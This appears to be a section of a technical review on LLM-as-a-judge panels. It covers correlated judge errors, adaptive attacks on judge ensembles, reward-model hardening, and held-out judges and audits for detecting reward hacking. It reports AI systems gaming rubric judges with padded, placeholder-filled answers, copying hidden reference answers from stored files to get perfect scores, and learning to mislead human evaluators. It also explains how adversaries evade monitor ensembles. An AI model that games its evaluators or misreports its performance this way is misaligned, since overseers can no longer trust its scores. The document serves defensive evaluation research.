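As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors. At the correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured, this limit is 2.6 for a panel of similar judges. Panels of five averaged 1.96 effective judges, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, found a similar limit with 21 judge configurations. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family contributed more than adding one with a new prompt.

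*Agreement Overstates Evidence* has the most recent measurements. It used ten open judges, made by giving five models two prompts each. It also tested recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
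| 21 configurations for product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten open judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five open judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a commercial judge and an open one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number of judges.

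However, a higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. Adding a judge that answered at random would raise it, because that judge's errors would be independent of the other judges'. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three commercial judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

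The effective number of judges can also underestimate how often a panel unanimously approves a bad output. The three judges with the shared flaw have an error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 1.7 independent judges. Raising their 5% false approval rate to the power of 1.7 suggests that about 0.6% of bad outputs should pass all three, but the true figure is 2%. In a real panel, described in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

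Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern when combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. But a defender needs ground-truth labels to know which judge is best, and the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed all its members.

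*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation between the panel's errors can fall while its majority decisions get worse. The researchers tried one rule that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors, and another that counts only support from outside the weak group. Each worked better on a different pattern of errors. When they trained a program on labelled examples to choose the rule, it chose a plain majority vote on all eight new datasets.

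### Optimizing against the combined score

All these measurements used ordinary outputs. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, instead tested committees of three, five and seven models against hidden instructions, and recommend committees with varied architectures. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* adds that the usual theorem about committees cannot explain their benefit here, because it assumes independent members. Maloyan and Namiot developed their attacks on individual models before testing them against the defences, so their results provide little evidence of how a committee would fare against an adversary who can query it.

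How much an ensemble slows such an adversary depends on the feedback the adversary gets. If it sees only yes-or-no verdicts and guesses at random, requiring approval from three judges instead of one raises the average number of submissions needed from 20 to 8,000, assuming each judge has a 5% false approval rate and their errors are independent. With the shared flaw, the average is only 50.

Adding independent judges multiplies the number of submissions an adversary needs when guessing, but only adds to the number needed when the adversary can follow a score. Suppose that three judges each score a different set of ten wording choices in an essay, as one judge did in the earlier example. Guessing now takes about a billion submissions on average, but an adversary who sees the mean score still needs at most 31, compared with 11 for one judge. Reporting the minimum score instead of the mean would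 hide some of the adversary's progress, because raising one judge's score doesn't change the minimum while another judge's score is lower. The ensemble helps most if the judges' criteria conflict, since there may then be no bad output that satisfies them all.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers. It assumed an adaptive adversary, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, with full access to the models. One target combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and it accepted an image only if none of them flagged it. The attack treated the three detectors as one and searched for the smallest alteration that would get past them all. It succeeded with alterations about 60% larger than those needed without any detector, but still too small for people to notice.

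Part of the reason was that attacks on one detector often fooled the others. The table names each detector by its first developer.

| Attack made against | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adding Gong's or Metzen's detector to Feinman's would catch about four fifths of the attacks that had fooled Feinman's, as long as the adversary didn't adapt. Adding Feinman's to either of the others would catch few of the attacks that the other detector had missed.

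*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few, and that many varied ones can cover each other's gaps. But one of the ensembles that He and colleagues defeated already had 21 classifiers, each trained to recognize either all ten digits or a different subset of them. The attack got every applicable classifier to agree on the wrong digit. The ensemble did make the attack harder, since it needed alterations 81% larger than for an unprotected classifier.

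These attacks used the models' weights, which an adversary querying a panel of commercial judges would not have. But the principle still applies to any feedback that combines the judges, and a policy trained on an ensemble's score is optimized using such feedback at every step.

### When disagreement is a warning

If an adversary optimizes an output against one judge, other judges will often give it a lower score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a policy on one reward model made a set of reward models agree less about how to rank its outputs. The effect was strongest among models with different pretraining and when the KL penalty was weak. A defender could therefore watch for growing disagreement over a training run, even if no single output looks suspicious.

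Maloyan and Namiot describe an extreme case, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle that rewarded essays for making language-model judges disagree. Penalizing disagreement would easily catch the winning essays, but an adversary who wants the whole panel's approval is trying to make the judges agree.

An adaptive adversary can also eliminate disagreement between answers. Another defence that He and colleagues attacked ran a classifier on an image and simplified versions of it, and rejected the image if the answers differed too much. On one set of photographs, the adversarial images produced less disagreement on average than the genuine ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that different models or seeds do not guarantee different errors once optimization begins.

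Disagreement between reward models is a poor measure of quality for ordinary outputs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and compared their disagreement with a ground-truth score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary outputs and −0.70 for outputs designed to fool one of the two models. The second figure overstates how well the method works, because the attack searched for outputs on which the models disagreed. Still, the result suggests that a defender should act only on unusually large disagreement, because penalizing small differences mostly adds noise.

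### Training a judge on outputs that fooled it

Bukharin and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to harden reward models in four steps:

1. They trained a policy to write answers that the target judge scored above its average for ordinary answers and that a second judge scored as low as possible.
2. They kept the answers that passed the target's threshold and caused unusually large disagreement.
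3. They paired each one with an ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the judge's training data.
4. They trained a new judge from scratch and attacked it again.

Here the second judge's low score replaces a human label as the evidence that an answer is bad. To check its reliability, the researchers had four people rate 50 samples for each attack method. They counted an attack as successful if the target gave a higher score to an answer that the people considered worse. The success rate was 100% against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% against Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% against Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model.

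Each model had a different flaw. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, the 70-billion-parameter model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the largest one rewarded missing punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly between some of these models and not at all between the two from Nvidia. Because the method favours flaws that the second judge lacks, it will mostly find attacks that transfer poorly, so these results don't show that the models' flaws are independent.

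After two rounds of hardening, the attack no longer worked. In ordinary policy training with the hardened judges, policies improved on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with standard judges. The whole process took 672 processor-hours, about three times the 224 needed for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar and the judge overfitted to them.

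### Whether closing one flaw is enough

Hardening can protect a judge against one attack while barely changing how often it makes mistakes elsewhere. It raised the accuracy of Bukharin and colleagues' judge on RewardBench, a standard test of ordinary comparisons, only from 83.29% to 83.99%.

When an adversary keeps searching, a judge's next most accessible flaw matters more than its average error rate. The adversary can find that flaw quickly, as happened in the runs with one flaw blocked. The timing formula from the same experiments (roughly 280 steps divided by exposure) helps explain when hardening is worth the effort. Suppose a judge has three flaws with exposures of 3, 2 and 0.1. Closing the first delays exploitation from step 93 to step 140. Closing the second as well delays it to about step 2,800, if the formula holds that far. The same amount of work can therefore delay exploitation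 a little or a lot, depending on how common the remaining flaws are.

The longer training runs with Bukharin and colleagues' judges suggest that their method fixed some of the flaws a policy would have found first. That their attack failed after two rounds is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one kind of search could no longer find flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that researchers report whether the exploiting behaviour persists after they close a loophole. For a hardened judge, that means starting a new search with a different method and measuring how long it takes to succeed.

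The method also misses flaws that both reward models share, no matter how many rounds it runs. If both models overrate a bad answer, they don't disagree, so the answer never enters the training data, a limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. This kind of hardening therefore removes the flaws that a varied ensemble would already have caught but leaves the shared ones, which defeat the ensemble too. Finding shared flaws takes evidence from outside the judges, such as human labels or direct tests of the answer.

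## Held-out judges

A judge is held out if its verdicts never reach whoever is optimizing the outputs, so the same model can be held out in one project and supply the training reward in another. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of judges only to detect gaming. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy on an ensemble's scores, so none of that ensemble's members are held out.

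### Audits and gates

In an audit, the second judge checks outputs that the first judge approved and reports only to the defender. If the second judge is instead used as a gate, it must approve every output before the defender accepts it, so each refusal gives the adversary one bit of information. If the adversary can tell that the second judge refused, it also learns that the output passed the first. This information accumulates, as it does when contestants reuse a test set, so a gate is no longer a held-out judge once the adversary starts learning from its refusals.

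A gate stays useful if nobody learns from the refusals. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a developer whose training ideas each have a 10% chance of producing a good model. A test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, the first model to pass is good with probability

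(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer trains each model to pass the test, and a bad model needs only a small change to pass, nearly all the models will pass and only about 10% of them will be good. Real developers fall between these cases, because they use past results to choose what to try next. The post acknowledges that choosing this way can overfit to the test, but argues that in practice it does much less damage than training on the test.

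An audit gives the adversary no feedback, but it can easily miss a single attack. If 10,000 approved outputs include one attack, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Audits are therefore better suited to a policy in training, which repeatedly exploits any flaw it has found. A gate makes more sense where one false approval would do serious harm.

### Choosing the version the judge prefers

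Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and has a held-out judge assess 200 outputs from each. The judge's long-run approval rate is 70% for every version, but chance moves each measured rate by about three points, so the highest of the ten will average about 75%. If the developer releases that version and reports 75%, they overstate its approval rate by five points. The judge is no longer held out, because the developer used its verdicts to choose a version, even though no version was trained on them.

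Testing the winner on new questions removes this error. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the error by choosing a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) using half of the test questions, then comparing its apparent gain on that half with its apparent gain on the other half.

If the versions differ in how well they exploit the judge's flaws, the winner may be the one that exploits them most. It will do equally well on new questions, so detecting this takes another judge that played no part in the choice. In *RecurSE* (2026), choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy alone picked a late, over-optimized one. On four other benchmarks, that checkpoint scored on average 5.41 points below the best that any checkpoint had reached, and on two of them it did worse than the original model.

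### A judge tuned on 15 directories

Developers can also overfit the judge itself, as happened with the code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a practitioner's account from September 2026. The judge's 1-to-5 ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set includes the 15 directories, so the drop is larger than it looks. The percentages correspond to 12 matches of 15 and 28 of 54, leaving 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But overfitting may not explain all of it. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while the ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned to match the engineers to within 0.3 points on average, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes. The 80% figure was also very uncertain because it was based on only 15 directories. Its 95% interval was roughly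 55% to 93%.

The 51.9% figure may be slightly too high, because it was the best result from six versions of the prompt, all scored on the same 54 repositories.

For its other optimization loops, the account recommends setting some test cases aside from the start and hiding them from the optimizer. Even the component running the loop sees only the overall pass rate on these held-out cases. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The account treats this as good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and the account reasonably calls them a smoke alarm.

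### What a widening gap shows

The approval gap is the optimized judge's approval rate minus the held-out judge's rate for the same outputs. A gap at the start of training may only mean one judge is more lenient, so Wahi suggests subtracting the initial gap from later ones. If the optimized judge's approval rises from 60% to 90% while the held-out judge's falls from 50% to 48%, the gap has widened by 32 points, which a fixed difference in leniency can't explain.

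Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a gap while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the training judge marked which ones an answer met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

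When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, a much more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts was still improving at the end.

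Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but audited the model every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In medicine, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

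A widening gap is strong evidence of gaming, but it could also appear if the held-out judge becomes less accurate as the outputs change. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This makes it much less likely that an error by Claude explains the gap.

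The researchers then tested a remedy that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. They compared five dropout rates, from 20% to 60%, using Claude's scores on the medical benchmark, and the best rate beat ordinary training by two points. Claude was no longer a held-out judge here, so the two-point gain may be slightly too high. This doesn't affect the decline under ordinary training.

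### What no gap can mean

If both judges' approval rises, the outputs may have improved, or they may exploit a flaw that the judges share. Zhou's experiment with a model that trained on its own verdicts shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. The table shows what a defender would have seen with each of several checks, including reference answers hidden from the judge. The approval rates combine Zhou's figures for correct and wrong answers in the mildest training run.

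| Check | Approved before training | Approved after training | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the optimized judge) | 72% | 92% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 85% | +1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 80% | +5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | +15 |
| Hidden reference answers | 21% | 20% | +21 |

A defender relying on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge would have seen almost no change in the gap and concluded that the policy had improved greatly. Using Llama instead would have revealed most of the gaming, though even Llama's approval rose slightly.

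Training on more judges made the flaw harder to detect. Zhou also rewarded a policy only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all approved its answer. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge not used in training approved 85% of them, up from 56%.

Judges can also share a flaw that comes from their instructions. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts in medicine, the panel's verdicts showed no sign of growing exploitation. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

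The rubrics seem to have caused much of this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The verdicts without a rubric are still only models' opinions, but they were a useful check because they didn't depend on the criteria the policy had learned to satisfy. A judge from a different developer would have missed the problem if it had used the same rubric. The policy that also won GPT-4.1's approval is another reason not to treat a second judge's agreement as proof of quality.

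### How many outputs to audit

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen approved outputs and finds no bad ones. If a share p of all approved outputs were bad, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^300

If 1% of approved outputs were bad, a random sample of 300 would contain no bad outputs about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of approved outputs are bad. A sample of n outputs with no bad ones gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs. Finding one bad output among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

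These limits hold only if the auditor's own verdicts are right. If the auditor misses a share m of the bad outputs that the first judge approved, the limit for a clean sample of 300 becomes

1% / (1 − m)

The limit is 2% if the auditor misses half of these outputs and 10% if it misses nine tenths. If it misses them all, a clean sample sets no limit. The share it misses, m, is the transfer rate from the first judge to the auditor, so an auditor's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to m.

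In the training run shown in the table, about 79% of the answers that the optimized judge approved were wrong. A random sample of 300 of these answers would contain about 236 wrong ones, but Gemma would reject at most about 20. An auditor who trusted Gemma would estimate that about 7% of the answers were wrong.

The sampled outputs also need to be independent. Zhou reports that a judge that first solved each problem itself approved none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts an upper limit of 1.0% on its false approval rate. But the answers came from repeated tests on the same 128 problems, so the true limit is probably higher.

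### What makes a check independent enough

A check is more useful the less it shares with the optimized judge, but the most independent checks don't work for every task.

| Check | What it may share with the optimized judge | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | Training text, rubrics and a preference for convincing answers | Any shared flaw | Low, though stronger judges cost more |
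| Hidden reference answers | Nothing, if they come from another source | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer | High to write, very low to use |
| Running the code | Nothing, if people write the tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover | Low, once the tests exist |
| Proof checker | Nothing, if people write the formal statement | A formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim | Low to run, often high to formalize |
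| Human experts | A preference for fluent, confident writing | Errors that take a long time to find | Highest |

In another of Zhou's experiments, which used no training, a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the best. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate, measured by running the code. With 16, it was 59 points higher, although the pass rate had only risen from 27% to 29%.

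A judge that must commit to its own answer first, as in Zhou's mathematics experiment, approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false approval rate then can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, so the method suits only capable judges. On the programming problems, the method cut the difference from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

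Reference answers are useful only while they stay hidden from the system being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes systems that found the expected answers in stored files and copied them. One scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-review test, but only 68.1% without access to the files. The developers noticed because one question was impossible. Its expected answer, included by mistake, treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. They now plant such questions deliberately, because a perfect score then suggests cheating.

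Human experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. In the same account, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, but an expert gave it 1 because it never released memory and would eventually crash. However, Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators. Expert review is also slow, since checking 300 outputs at ten minutes each takes 50 hours.

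A held-out judge from another model family is much cheaper, even though Yang, Guo and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per token for Claude as for GPT-4o-mini. They could afford Claude because they used it only for an audit every 20 steps, while GPT-4o-mini scored every training answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

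Keeping a judge out of training also means the policy can't learn from it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, points out that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, training on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts instead of GPT-4o-mini's reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 to 0.95 points. A developer who can afford only one strong judge may therefore do better to train on it and audit with reference answers, software tests or a small sample checked by experts.
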